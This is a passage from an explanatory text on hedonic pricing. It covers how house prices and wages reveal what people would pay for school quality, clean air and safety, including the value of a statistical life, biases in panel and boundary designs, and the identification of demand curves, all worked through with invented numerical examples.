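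In an invented example with linear price schedules, a house costs $200,000 plus an amount for each point of its school's test score. A reform raises the weak school's score from 50 to 70 and leaves the strong school's at 80. Over the same years, the price per point rises from $2,000 to $2,500, perhaps because the reform publishes the scores and parents start paying attention.

| | House near the weak school | House near the strong school |
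|---|---|---|
| Score before and after | 50, then 70 | 80, then 80 |
| Price before, at $2,000 a point | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Price after, at $2,500 a point | $375,000 | $400,000 |
| Change in price | +$75,000 | +$40,000 |

The house near the weak school gained $35,000 more in value than the other house for 20 extra points, or $1,750 a point. Nobody in the town valued a point at that amount. Buyers were willing to pay $2,000 for another point before the reform and $2,500 after it.

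The algebra shows where the error comes from. Call the two slopes s₁ and s₂. Subtracting the old price from the new one gives:

change in price = s₂ × gain in score + (s₂ − s₁) × old score

A regression of price changes on gains leaves out the old score, which again causes omitted-variable bias. The estimate is s₂ + (s₂ − s₁) × k, where s₁ and s₂ are the old and new prices of a point and k is the difference in old scores associated with each extra point of gain. The weak school started 30 points lower and gained 20 points more, so k is −1.5 and the estimate is $2,500 − $750 = $1,750, which is too low. If the price of a point had instead fallen to $1,000, the estimate would have been $2,500, which is too high. The direction of the error depends on how the price schedule moved and which places improved.

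Kuminoff and Pope, in *Do “Capitalization Effects” for Public Goods Reveal the Public’s Willingness to Pay?*, worked out when capitalization effects equal willingness to pay. For a tiny change in the amenity, tastes, incomes and building costs must stay the same. For larger changes, each unit of the amenity must also have the same price all along the price schedule, and that price must not respond to the change in the amenity. The only obvious way to meet that last condition is for people to value the next unit equally however much they already have, which is hard to believe of schools or clean air. Many studies had still assumed, without testing, that the schedule stayed fixed over 10 to 20 years.

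### School quality in five American cities

Kuminoff and Pope measured how much this matters in practice. They studied Los Angeles, Philadelphia, Detroit, Portland in Oregon, and Fairfax County in Virginia in the 2003 and 2007 school years. Between those years, the federal No Child Left Behind law made schools publish standardized test results, and house prices boomed. Scores rose most at the schools that started lowest, as in the invented example.

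Their preferred estimates came from about 43,000 sales within 0.2 miles of a school boundary, with separate price schedules for the two years. In cities where parents could choose any school in their district, they used the boundaries between districts. They controlled for property taxes and neighbourhood make-up. The table gives the average household's estimated willingness to pay for 1% higher test scores, in year-2000 dollars.

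| Method | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Single year, boundary comparison | $536 | $688 |
| Single year, same houses, no boundary comparison | $1,041 | $1,660 |
| Price changes from 2003 to 2007 | $134 | $152 |

In 2003, ignoring hidden neighbourhood attributes gave an estimate 94% higher than the boundary estimate. Using price changes and assuming a fixed price schedule gave one 75% lower. These differences measure bias only if the boundary estimate is correct, and it may not be, because school boundaries have problems of their own.

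The $134 figure could also be low because neighbourhoods with improving schools were getting worse in some unrecorded way. It came from simple differences in prices and scores, with no instrument to rule this out. Kuminoff and Pope checked by also comparing price changes across the boundaries, which raised the 2003 figure only to $169, though the estimates for individual cities were imprecise. Their evidence that the schedules had moved was stronger, since statistical tests rejected a constant schedule in all five cities, though only narrowly in Philadelphia.

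### Can before-and-after studies be repaired?

One response is to let the slopes change by including the old score in the regression. The analyst can then estimate s₂ and the change in slope separately, which removes the bias in the invented example. Economists call this generalized difference-in-differences. It helps less when a hidden attribute stays constant but its price changes. If a sea view adds $50,000 to the price of a house one year and $70,000 a few years later, subtracting the old price from the new one leaves $20,000 that is due to the view, and the analyst can't remove it without data on views. When Kuminoff and Pope added old scores, the results for Fairfax and Detroit improved but were still 45 to 62% below the boundary estimates, and the results for the other three cities were too imprecise to use.

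Another reply is to find an instrument unrelated both to where each place started and to later hidden changes. If improvements reached schools at random, regardless of their old scores, k would be zero and the regression would recover s₂, the value of a point after the reform. Pollution rules generally don't meet this condition because they target dirty places, though places just above and just below the legal ceiling may come close to meeting it.

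Even a perfect instrument recovers only the later valuation. Kuminoff and Pope give the case of an improvement so large that nobody would pay for any more of the amenity. The later valuation is then zero, as it would be if people had never cared about the amenity, so the analyst could not tell whether the policy was very successful or pointless.

A third reply is to settle for a lower bound on the benefit. Banzhaf, in *Panel Data Hedonics*, showed that these price effects can measure a movement along the later schedule, and that this movement is such a bound. In the example, the family near the improved school pays $375,000. On the new schedule, the same house with a school still scoring 50 would cost $325,000. The family could have saved $50,000 by accepting the worse school and chose not to, so the improvement is worth at least $50,000 to them. The same reasoning bounded the value of clean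 air from the houses a buyer passed over, and here it is applied to a whole policy.

To estimate this bound, the analyst must still allow the schedule to change. Bishop and colleagues note that the result holds even when moving is costly and when people can move in from other cities. Chen and colleagues put the bound at 75 to 92% of the full benefit. They say it can fail if improving one house directly changes the prices of others, or if landlords lose money overall when they alter their buildings in response. For a harm, such as a new landfill, the same calculation overstates the damage. An official can fairly safely approve a clean-up that costs less than the lower bound, but one that costs more may still be worthwhile.

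### Regression against machine learning

Chen and colleagues compared ways of estimating this movement along the later schedule, using the imaginary amenities they had placed in upstate New York. Among the conventional regressions, generalized difference-in-differences beat the versions with fixed slopes in every scenario. They also tested a causal forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees to find similar sales and compares those near the amenity with those farther away. It did about as well as the best regression overall, and better when at least 3,000 sales were close to an amenity.

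The gap between the regression and the causal forest grew when Chen and colleagues made the amenity itself shift the price schedule nonlinearly. As they strengthened this shift, the regression's typical error in large samples more than tripled, while the causal forest's rose only modestly. The regression's margins of error were also too narrow unless calculated with a more conservative method, which made them far wider than the causal forest's.

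Cutting the older sales had improved the regression but tended to help the causal forest less. Geographic data helped the forest when Chen and colleagues used them only to predict prices, but not when they also used them to match houses. The random sites left out the case that worries economists most, in which polluters choose cheap land in places already declining.

### Which error is worse?

Economists disagree about which of these problems to deal with first. Some give priority to credible causal estimates, arguing that a regression on a single year's sales has a clear interpretation only if no important attribute is missing, and one usually is. The 94% error in the school study supports them, as do the older pollution estimates with the wrong sign. Outsiders can also check an assumption behind an estimate based on a regulation or a boundary, as Sager and Singer did by looking for effects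 where there should have been none.

Other researchers give priority to estimates with a clear welfare meaning. Bishop and colleagues, who want estimates that have this meaning and are also free of bias from hidden attributes, warn that an analyst can end up with a defensible estimate of some effect but no way to connect it to what people would pay. They cite simulations by Klaiber and Smith in which a naive single-year regression sometimes came closer to willingness to pay than a more sophisticated before-and-after design, because the price schedule had changed between the two periods.

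Part of the disagreement is about which question to answer. The change in house prices is enough to measure how much wealth homeowners gained from the Clean Air Act, but deciding whether to clean the air further requires knowing what people would give up for it. For that purpose, a boundary comparison within a single year is probably the best of these designs, because it removes many hidden attributes and uses only one price schedule. However, it works only for amenities that change at a boundary, and Bishop and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether people who live near such boundaries have the same tastes as everyone else.

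## Wages and the price of dangerous work

A job, like a house, is a bundle of attributes, including the wage, hours, noise, colleagues and some chance of dying at work. If people dislike danger, an employer has to pay more to fill a dangerous job than the same workers could earn somewhere safe. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. Adam Smith described the idea, and in 1976 Thaler and Rosen fitted it into Rosen's theory of implicit prices. Workers in their model buy safety by accepting lower pay, so the rate at which wages rise with risk should show how much pay they would give up to be safer, just as the rate at which house prices rise with air quality shows what buyers would give up for cleaner air.

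An employer pays more to a better worker, whereas a house costs the same whoever buys it. An analyst studying wages therefore has to worry about unmeasured attributes of the worker as well as those of the job.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a worker will just accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year in return for an extra $1,000 of annual pay. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year on average, and together they will receive $10 million. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life:

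value of a statistical life = extra pay / extra risk of death = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

The $10 million figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and like the implicit price of clean air, it holds only at the margin. It does not mean that any of the 10,000 workers has agreed to die for that amount.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, for analyses with a 2025 base year. At that figure, a road-safety programme that costs $100 million and prevents eight deaths is worth funding, because its benefit is about $114 million. At $10 million, it would not be. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has since raised the figure only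 to account for higher prices and real incomes, without using new evidence about workers' choices.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will no longer put a dollar value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the agency thought comparing costs with a dollar figure for health benefits conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the agency will still count companies' costs in dollars, which makes the comparison lopsided. Reporting a range of dollar values would convey the uncertainty and still count the benefit.

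### Jobs differ in other ways too

The estimates rest on small differences in pay. At a value of $6 million per statistical life, one more death per 100,000 workers each year adds $60 to an annual wage of $40,000. Almost anything the analyst has not measured could change pay by more than that.

Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant as well. Roofers work in the cold and carry heavy loads, and an analyst with no data on either will count the pay for cold and lifting as pay for danger. If dangerous jobs have unrecorded attractions, such as good health insurance, the analyst will instead underestimate the pay for danger.

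Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree about which firms pay the most but disagree about which they would rather work for. They attributed half of the spread in what the same person earns to aspects of jobs other than pay. The risk of death is only one of those aspects, and probably a minor one for most jobs.

### Abler workers can afford safer jobs

Employers can often tell which workers are more productive, but a survey records only traits such as education and age. Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and Unobserved Productivity*, studied how much this missing information distorts the estimates. An abler worker could earn more in any job. Like most people with more money, she gives up some of that pay for safety, taking a safer job than the one that would pay her most. Safe jobs therefore fill up with people who would have been well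 paid anywhere.

In an invented example, two workers look identical in the data. For both, each reduction of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly risk of death lowers pay by $1,000.

| | Pay in the risky job (4 deaths in 10,000) | Pay in the safe job (1 death in 10,000) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive worker | $44,000 | $41,000 | Risky job |
| More productive worker | $56,000 | $53,000 | Safe job |

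Two workers could each earn $3,000 more in a risky job than in a safe one, for an extra risk of 3 in 10,000. The abler worker turns that money down and earns $53,000 in the safe job, so her value of a statistical life is at least $10 million. The other worker takes the risky job and earns $44,000. To an analyst who sees only their wages and risks, the extra risk seems to go with $9,000 less pay, or −$3,000 for each 1 in 10,000, which gives a value of a statistical life of −$30 million.

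This is omitted-variable bias, with ability as the missing attribute. The $12,000 difference in earning power, spread over three units of risk, puts the measured premium $4,000 a unit below the true premium of $1,000. If the abler worker could have earned only $3,000 more than the other in the same job, the measured premium would have been zero.

Hwang and colleagues concluded that the bias could be surprisingly large. In one illustration using Thaler and Rosen's estimates, they calculated that standard methods could understate the value of a statistical life by as much as 90%.

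A simpler explanation for a missing premium is that employers don't pay one. Some economists have argued that workers need little safety regulation because higher wages already compensate them fully for the risks. Dorman and Boden, in *Risk without reward* (2023), call that compensation a myth. A wage regression alone cannot settle the dispute, because it could show a premium near zero either if workers received nothing for the danger or if they were fully compensated but differences in ability hid the premium. The case for regulation is much stronger if they received nothing.

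### Careful workers and the last one hired

Workers also differ in how good they are at avoiding harm. Shogren and Stamland (2002) showed in *Skill and the Value of Life* that this tends to push up the estimated value of life.

Suppose everyone values safety at $5 million per statistical life. In one mine, two-thirds of the workers are careful and face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, while the rest are clumsy and face 4 in 10,000. A careful worker needs an extra $500 a year to take the job, and a clumsy one needs $2,000. If the mine cannot fill its posts without the clumsy workers and pays everyone the same, they all get the extra $2,000. The official statistics show only the average risk, which is 2 in 10,000. An analyst who divides $2,000 by that average gets $10 million per statistical life, twice the value the workers actually place on safety.

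The error arises because employers must set the wage high enough to attract the most reluctant worker they hire, while the death rate is an average over all workers. In Shogren and Stamland's simulations, the estimate could be several times too high. In theory, therefore, the bias can be large in either direction, depending on whether the hidden differences between workers are mainly in general ability or in the ability to stay safe.

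### Following workers from job to job

If different people hold the safe and the dangerous jobs, one remedy is to follow the same person in both. Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2005), in *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life*, followed 2,108 American men through five rounds of a household survey between 1993 and 2001. They measured each man's risk by the death rate for his combination of industry and occupation, one of 720, and compared changes in his pay with changes in that risk. The effects of ability, carefulness and taste for danger cancel out as long as these traits stay the same, just as the effects of a house's fixed attributes cancel out when two sales of the same house are compared.

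Subtracting a man's wage and risk at one interview from those at a later one biases the estimated effect of risk on wages towards zero. His risk usually changes little between interviews, so errors in the death rates make up a larger share of the change than of the level. Kniesner and colleagues reduced these errors by averaging deaths over three or eleven years.

Their main estimates ran from $5.3 million to $6.7 million in 2001 dollars. Methods that ignored both hidden differences between workers and errors in the risk data gave values up to four times too high. They concluded that Shogren and Stamland's upward bias was the stronger in practice.

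Evidence from Brazil makes that conclusion less secure. *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility* (Lavetti and Schmutte, 2018) used nationwide records from 2003 to 2010 that linked workers to their employers. It found that the usual methods of following workers over time worsened a downward bias in estimates of the extra pay for dangerous work.

A likely reason is that people tend to change jobs when they find something better, and a better employer may offer both more pay and more safety. Suppose a woman moves to a firm that pays everyone $6,000 more for the same work. Her new job is also safer by 2 in 10,000, for which she gives up $2,000, so her pay rises by $4,000. An analyst who looks only at her pay and risk would calculate a value of minus $20 million, because her pay rose as her risk fell. An analyst who also knows about the firm's $6,000 premium can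 subtract it, which leaves a $2,000 pay cut and the correct value of $10 million. Lavetti and Schmutte's remedy similarly controls for unmeasured differences between establishments.

The American and Brazilian researchers interpreted a similar pattern in opposite ways. Kniesner and colleagues got lower values when they followed workers and took this to mean that they had removed an upward bias. Lavetti and Schmutte took their low values to mean that the method had made a downward bias worse. Both could be right about their own countries. But Kniesner and colleagues measured risk by industry and occupation and did not control for individual employers, so their figure may be too low if American job-changers also move to better firms. In a later review, *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, Lavetti (2023) wrote that following workers had reduced the bias from hidden ability but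 had also shown the importance of other biases.

### What soldiers would accept

Data from the US Army avoid some of these problems because the Army is a single employer that sets pay by rule. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) studies 429,375 soldiers who became eligible for a second term between 2002 and 2010. The Army's bonuses for staying vary by occupation and change often and without warning. Commanders cannot raise the bonus for a soldier they especially want to keep, so ability has much less influence on the offer than it would in a civilian firm.

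Danger varied over the same years, with the four-year death rate for infantrymen rising from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 in 2007. Soldiers also had a good idea of the risk, since newspapers reported the deaths and most of the sample had been deployed to a combat zone. Civilian workers may know far less about the dangers of their jobs.

Greenberg and colleagues fitted a random utility model of soldiers' decisions to stay or leave. An extra $1,000 of bonus raised the chance of staying by 0.46 percentage points, and one more expected death per 1,000 soldiers over four years lowered it by about 0.26 points. Offsetting that extra risk therefore takes a bonus of about $565 (0.26 / 0.46 × $1,000), and dividing by 1 in 1,000 gives a value of $565,000 per statistical life. In most of their models, the average value was between $500,000 and $900,000 in 2019 dollars, less than a tenth of the typical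 civilian estimate.

Adding controls hardly changed the result, even when the comparison was limited to soldiers who had joined in the same year and occupation and for the same length of service. Unobserved factors could still affect the estimate. The Army may have raised bonuses in occupations that soldiers were already leaving, which would make bonuses seem less effective than they are. Because the estimate divides by the effect of bonuses, it would then be too high. Correcting this would lower the estimate for soldiers even further below the one for civilians.

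Rates of wounding and death moved together so closely (a correlation of 0.93) that the model could not separate their effects. Its estimate of what soldiers would pay to reduce their risk of death therefore probably includes some of what they would pay to avoid being wounded. The prospect of combat also attracts some soldiers, which would make them seem less averse to the risk of death than they are. Greenberg and colleagues controlled for how often each occupation deployed but acknowledge that they cannot rule out other hidden influences.

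### Why the estimates still disagree

Before researchers began following workers over time, estimates of the value of a statistical life ranged from about $0 to almost $30 million, according to Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues in *The Value of a Statistical Life*. The published version (2012) narrowed the range to between $4 million and $10 million. Controlling for hidden differences between workers mattered most, and the choice of method for doing so mattered less. The Brazilian results, however, suggest that the choice can matter a lot.

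Designs that don't rely on job changes give somewhat higher values. Greenberg and colleagues cite Lee and Taylor (2019), who used randomly assigned federal safety inspections as an instrument for risk and got $8.5 million to $10.6 million. They also cite Rohlfs and colleagues (2015), who used changes in air-bag rules and got median values of $10.6 million to $13.0 million. The same hidden attribute is unlikely to bias such different methods, so their fairly similar estimates are reassuring.

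Published estimates could also share a bias from selective publication. Economists expect the premium for danger to be positive, so a researcher who finds a negative one has good reason to suspect a mistake and try other controls. A researcher who finds a value of $8 million does not. Suppose the true value is $5 million and each study has a standard error of $5 million. If journals publish only positive results that pass the usual test of statistical significance, every published estimate will be above about $9.8 million, nearly twice the true value. Averaging more published estimates would not remove this bias. A range of earlier estimates that starts at about zero fits this pattern, although upward biases like the one Shogren and Stamland describe would also produce few negative values.

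Part of the spread in estimates probably reflects real differences in how much people mind danger. At an expected risk of 8 deaths per 1,000 over four years, Greenberg and colleagues estimated the value of a statistical life at $2.8 million for men in noncombat occupations and $370,000 for men in combat ones. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) cite the unusual preferences of people in dangerous jobs as one reason to ask a broader population directly about longer life.

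The value also depends on how much danger a person already faces. For men in combat occupations, it rose from $180,000 at 1 death per 1,000 to about $2 million at 24 per 1,000. Because the value rises with risk and most civilian jobs are far safer than these, the Army's higher risks cannot explain why soldiers' values are lower. A single average is also not enough to judge a large change in risk. Greenberg and colleagues calculated that applying the Army-wide average to everyone would understate soldiers' losses from the added danger of the Afghanistan and Iraq wars by 40%.

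## Different tastes facing one price schedule

The Army study could trace how the value of safety changed with the level of danger because bonuses and death rates both varied a lot over eight years. In housing data, the analyst usually sees each buyer choose only one house. That choice reveals one point on her demand curve for clean air, which gives her marginal willingness to pay at every amount. Many other curves pass through the same point, so the analyst can't tell which one is hers, even if the data include every attribute and the estimated price schedule is exactly right.

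### One purchase, many demand curves

Suppose that in some town the next unit of clean air adds 2 + z thousand dollars to the price of a house that already has z units. Two buyers, Ann and Beth, look identical in the data, but Beth cares more about clean air. The next unit is worth 6 − z thousand dollars to Ann and 10 − z thousand to Beth. Each buys clean air until the next unit costs what it is worth to her:

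Ann: 6 − z = 2 + z, so she chooses 2 units, where the implicit price is $4,000.

Beth: 10 − z = 2 + z, so she chooses 4 units, where the implicit price is $6,000.

Each woman's valuation of clean air falls by $1,000 with every unit, but a line through these two points rises by $1,000 a unit, as if people valued clean air more the more of it they had. The line is 2 + z, which is the slope of the price schedule, and more buyers from the same town would only add points to it. An analyst who reads it as a valuation curve is treating two people's choices as if one person had made them. The same mistake can occur when a reward model pools the judgements of raters who disagree.

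The analyst can't fix this by assuming that demand slopes downward, because she doesn't know how steeply it slopes. Each row of this table describes a pair of buyers who would have chosen the same houses as Ann and Beth.

| Change in each buyer's valuation per unit | Ann's valuation of the next unit ($1,000s) | Beth's valuation of the next unit ($1,000s) | Value to Ann of going from 2 units to 4 |
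|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | $8,000 |
| −$1,000 | 6 − z | 10 − z | $6,000 |
| −$2,000 | 8 − 2z | 14 − 2z | $4,000 |

Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning even unlimited data of this kind would be consistent with more than one answer. This ambiguity does not matter for small improvements, but for a two-unit improvement, the highest possible value in the table is twice the lowest.

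### Rosen's second stage and what was wrong with it

Rosen's 1974 article proposed estimating demand in two stages. The analyst first estimates the price schedule, then regresses the implicit price at each buyer's house on the amount of the amenity there and on the buyer's characteristics, such as income.

James Brown and Harvey Rosen (a different Rosen) objected in 1982 that the implicit prices contain no new information. The analyst calculates them from the amounts, using the price schedule she has just estimated. If the schedule's slope at amount z is 2 + z, regressing the implicit prices on z gives 2 + z again, with a perfect fit. If the schedule is a straight line, the implicit prices don't vary, so the regression has no variation to explain.

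In 1987 Timothy Bartik and Dennis Epple separately pointed out another problem, which is that buyers choose the amount and the implicit price together. Beth's stronger taste for clean air leads her to pick a house with more of it, and on this schedule more clean air comes with a higher implicit price. Her taste is missing from the data, so the regression has omitted-variable bias, this time from an unmeasured attribute of the buyer.

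For an ordinary good, economists would look for an instrument on the supply side, such as a bad harvest, which raises the price of wheat for everyone, whatever their tastes. But a home buyer's tastes also determine which seller she buys from. If some builders can build cheaply where the air is clean, people like Beth will tend to buy from them, so the builders' costs are related to the buyers' tastes.

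The resulting errors can be large. In the working paper *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, Bishop and Timmins (2011) simulated 5,000 buyers whose valuations fell by 0.3 with each unit. With two markets that had similar price schedules, Rosen's second stage gave an average slope of +0.66 instead of −0.3. With 50 markets and the widest price differences they tried, it still gave only −0.06.

### Who ends up with the most clean air

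The difficulty is that buyers choose their own level of an amenity. Yinger and Nguyen-Hoang (2015), in *Hedonic Vices*, explain that households who would bid more for an extra unit at any given level end up where the level is highest. At higher levels, any given household would pay less for an extra unit, but the households buying there have stronger tastes for the amenity. The slope of the price schedule combines these two effects.

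They add that a household with a strong taste for an amenity may buy so much of it that it faces a lower implicit price than a household with a weaker taste. Suppose that in another town the next unit costs 5 − z/2 thousand dollars, so each unit is cheaper than the last. Ann again chooses 2 units, at an implicit price of $4,000. Carol, whose valuation is 8 − z, chooses 6 units, at an implicit price of $2,000. At any level of air quality, Carol would pay $2,000 more than Ann for the next unit, but at the houses they chose, her marginal willingness to pay is half of Ann's.

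The line through their two choices slopes down by $500 a unit, while each woman's valuation falls by $1,000 a unit. This error is harder to notice than the one in the first town because the analyst expected a downward slope.

### Comparing several markets

Bartik's own remedy was to use data from several markets. Suppose a second town has the same mix of buyers as the first, but the next unit of clean air costs 4 + z thousand dollars there. Buyers like Ann choose 1 unit, at an implicit price of $5,000, and buyers like Beth choose 3 units, at $7,000. The average is 2 units at $6,000, compared with 3 units at $5,000 in the first town. The line through the two averages falls by $1,000 per unit, which is the true slope of the buyers' demand.

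This works only if households that look alike in the data have the same hidden tastes in both towns. *Partial Identification of Amenity Demand Functions* (Zhang, Boyle and Kuminoff, 2015) gives two reasons to doubt that they do. First, people move partly for amenities, especially in retirement, and the number of Americans who moved between states from 2000 to 2010 was equivalent to 23% of the population. Second, places can shape tastes. For example, people who grow up near a beach may learn to surf and then want to stay near one.

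If people who love clean air avoid the second town, so that valuations there are $1,000 lower, its average buyer has 1.5 units at $5,500, and the estimated slope is −$333 a unit. Zhang and colleagues point out that an analyst who knows the direction of the sorting can still use the estimate as a bound, and here could conclude that valuations fall by at least $333 a unit. If the people who value clean air most live in the dirtier town, perhaps because they have learned from smog alerts what smog does, the estimated slope is too steep instead. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to estimate ranges for what owners of lakefront houses in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont would pay for clearer water.

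### Using the curve of the price schedule

Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2004), in *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models*, proved that data from a single market are usually enough to infer what people value, under certain assumptions. By the 1990s most economists believed such data could never be enough, because they treated the slope of the price schedule as a straight line, which discards useful information. Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim complained that "issues of identification are confused with issues of estimation", as Murphy quotes them. Rosen's regression gives the wrong answer, but that does not prove that the data are insufficient.

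A simple example shows how the curve helps. Suppose the amount a buyer would pay for one more unit of clean air rises by a fixed amount with each extra $10,000 of income and falls by another fixed amount with each unit the buyer already has. The analyst knows neither amount, but she knows the price schedule. The implicit price rises by $1,000 with each unit at low levels of air quality and by $2,000 at high levels.

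A richer buyer chooses more clean air. For her to choose one more unit than a poorer buyer, her extra income must make up for both the higher implicit price and the fall in her valuation of each additional unit. If valuations don't fall, moving up a unit takes twice as much extra income at high levels of clean air as at low ones ($2,000 against $1,000). If they fall by $1,000 a unit, it takes only 1.5 times as much ($3,000 against $2,000). The analyst can therefore work out how steeply valuations fall by comparing the incomes of people who choose different levels of clean air. If the implicit price rose at the same rate everywhere, moving up a unit would take the same extra income at every level, however steeply valuations fell, and the analyst couldn't infer the slope from this comparison.

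The calculation depends on the assumed effect of income. If extra income had only three-quarters as much effect on rich buyers as on poor ones, the ratio would be 2, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that valuations are constant. Ekeland and colleagues' general result does not fix the shape of such effects in advance, but it requires the influences on a buyer's valuation to add up rather than multiply. Hidden taste must also be unrelated to recorded traits. One of Ekeland and colleagues' methods needs full statistical independence, while another needs only the average hidden taste to be the same at every level of a trait such as income.

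### Ranking buyers by taste

Another approach restricts the shape of people's preferences, usually by assuming that a person with a stronger taste values the next unit more at every level. This assumption is called single crossing. Ranking buyers who look alike in the data by the amount they choose then also ranks them by taste. For example, the buyer at the 70th percentile of this group for clean air chosen is also at the 70th percentile for taste for clean air.

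A single ranking is no longer possible when people differ in their tastes for several attributes. *Single Market Nonparametric Identification of Multi-Attribute Hedonic Equilibrium Models* (Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues, 2014) solves this with optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. Under the paper's conditions, an analyst can match combinations of tastes to bundles of attributes in a single market.

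In return, the analyst has to specify in advance the distribution of hidden tastes and how they combine with the attributes. Random utility models in which tastes vary usually start from an assumed distribution too. For Ann and Beth, the estimated slope depends on this assumption. If the analyst assumes that their valuations differ by $4,000 at any given level, she gets the correct slope of −$1,000. If she assumes a difference of $2,000, she gets flat demand curves, and if she assumes $6,000, she gets a slope of −$2,000. These are the three rows of the earlier table, and she cannot determine which is right using data from one market.

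### How far a constant value misses

Many studies avoid the problem by multiplying marginal willingness to pay by the size of the change, which assumes that each unit is worth the same to the buyer. The table shows the results of this and other shortcuts when Ann's air improves from 2 units to 4 and Beth's worsens from 4 to 2.

| Method | Ann's gain | Beth's loss |
|---|---|---|
| True demand curves | $6,000 | $14,000 |
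| Constant valuation | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Rosen's second stage | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Valuation halves when the amount doubles | $5,500 | $16,600 |

A constant valuation overstates gains and understates losses, because a unit is worth less the more units a person already has. Rosen's second stage makes both errors worse. The assumption in the last row is common in economics, and Murphy calls it arbitrary but hardly radical. In this example, its estimate is close for Ann and 19% too high for Beth.

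Bishop and Timmins (2019), in *Estimating the marginal willingness to pay function without instrumental variables*, estimated how much this matters for violent crime in the San Francisco Bay Area. They avoided the problem with Rosen's second stage by treating the crime rate a buyer chose as the outcome to be explained by the price schedule, her recorded traits and her hidden taste. They then found the demand curve that made the observed choices most likely, assuming that hidden tastes follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the recorded traits. In their 2011 simulations this method recovered the true slope of −0.3 almost exactly, but the simulated tastes followed a bell curve, as the method assumes.

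They found that with each additional violent crime per 100,000 residents, the amount a buyer would pay to avoid one more rose by 16 cents. Murphy reports the resulting values that people who bought homes in 1999 placed on the actual changes in crime over one year.

| Method | Average value where crime fell | Average value where crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop and Timmins's demand curve | $652 | −$1,710 |
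| Constant valuation | $858 | −$1,194 |
| Rosen's second stage | $878 | −$1,147 |

If their demand curve is right, a constant valuation overstates the benefit of falling crime by 32% and understates the harm of rising crime by 30%. An official who relied on a constant valuation would be too willing to accept a policy that made some areas safer and others more dangerous.

The direction of these errors is more certain than their size. In the 2011 version, the slope was 10 cents, and assuming a constant valuation overstated gains by about half and understated losses by about 40%. The average value of a reduction in that version was $270, less than half the later figure. The later version used a more flexible price schedule and a somewhat different sample, so those choices affected the dollar value more than letting demand slope did.

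The method also assumes the estimated price schedule is correct, so any hidden attribute that biases the schedule biases the demand curve too. In the 2011 version, property crime appeared to raise house prices in several years, which was a warning sign. Bishop and Timmins suspected that poorer neighbourhoods reported less of their property crime.

### When the schedule itself changes

A policy can also change what people pay for an amenity without changing the amenity. For example, if schools give more priority to children who live nearby, homes near good schools will cost more and homes near weak ones less. *Demand and Welfare Analysis with Hedonic Budget Constraints* (Bhattacharya, Oparina and Xu, 2026) calculates how much money each household would need after such a change to be as well off as before.

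Their method combines rankings with data from several markets. They assume that people's tastes differ along a single scale and that, among households with the same recorded traits, the mix of tastes is the same in every market. They can then match the household at, say, the 75th percentile in one market with the one at the 75th percentile in another. In the two towns with different air prices, this would correctly match Beth, who bought 4 units at $6,000, with her counterpart, who bought 3 at $7,000.

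One application of the method used data on 6,500 rented homes in the nine regions of England. It simulated a hypothetical reform that strengthened the link between rent and school quality from its level in Yorkshire to its level in the North West. Among households with the median income, those a quarter of the way up the scale of taste for good schools gained about £7.50 a week, and those in the middle gained £3.50. Those three-quarters of the way up lost £1.50 because the homes they preferred had become more expensive.

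Bhattacharya and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, and the data are not ideal. About two-thirds of the households were social tenants, for whom officials allocate homes by need and set the rents, though the pattern was similar among private renters. The link between rent and school quality was statistically significant in only three regions. Assuming equal tastes is perhaps safer here than in the American studies of amenities, because about 95% of the variation in school quality was within regions and few people would move across the country for a better school. The figures also assume that moving is free, which overstates the gains and understates the losses.

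### What an analyst can say without the whole curve

Bishop and colleagues concluded that economists had not adopted any of the methods for estimating demand curves as best practice. One alternative is to follow the same buyer through two purchases. If Ann buys 2 units at an implicit price of $4,000 and later, under a different price schedule, buys 1 unit at $5,000, the analyst can draw a straight demand curve through the two points. The analyst doesn't have to assume anything about how Ann's tastes compare with anyone else's, but does have to assume that Ann's tastes and income haven't changed. That is a strong assumption, because people often move when they have a child or get a better job.

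Bishop and Timmins (2018), in *Using panel data to easily estimate hedonic demand functions*, did this for clean air in the Bay Area. Demand curves varied considerably across buyers, and the estimated value of a large change in air quality differed substantially from existing methods' estimates. Banzhaf showed that a straight line is still a reasonable approximation when demand curves are not straight.

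With only one purchase, the analyst can still set bounds by assuming that demand does not slope upward. Ann would pay at most $4,000 for each further unit, so going from 2 units to 4 is worth between zero and $8,000 to her. Beth values each of her last two units at no less than $6,000, so together they are worth at least $12,000 to her, and the only upper limit is what she can afford. *Estimating households' willingness to pay* (Griffith and Nesheim, 2010) uses similar reasoning to bound what shoppers would pay for attributes of food.

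Bounds from one purchase can therefore justify rejecting a project but not approving one. If cleaning Ann's air by 2 units costs more than $8,000 per household like hers, the project isn't worth it to them, but if it costs less, the analyst can't tell, because the lower bound is zero. A second purchase narrows the range. If Ann has also bought 1 unit at $5,000, with the same tastes and income, then going from 1 unit to 2 is worth between $4,000 and $5,000 to her, whatever the shape of her demand curve.

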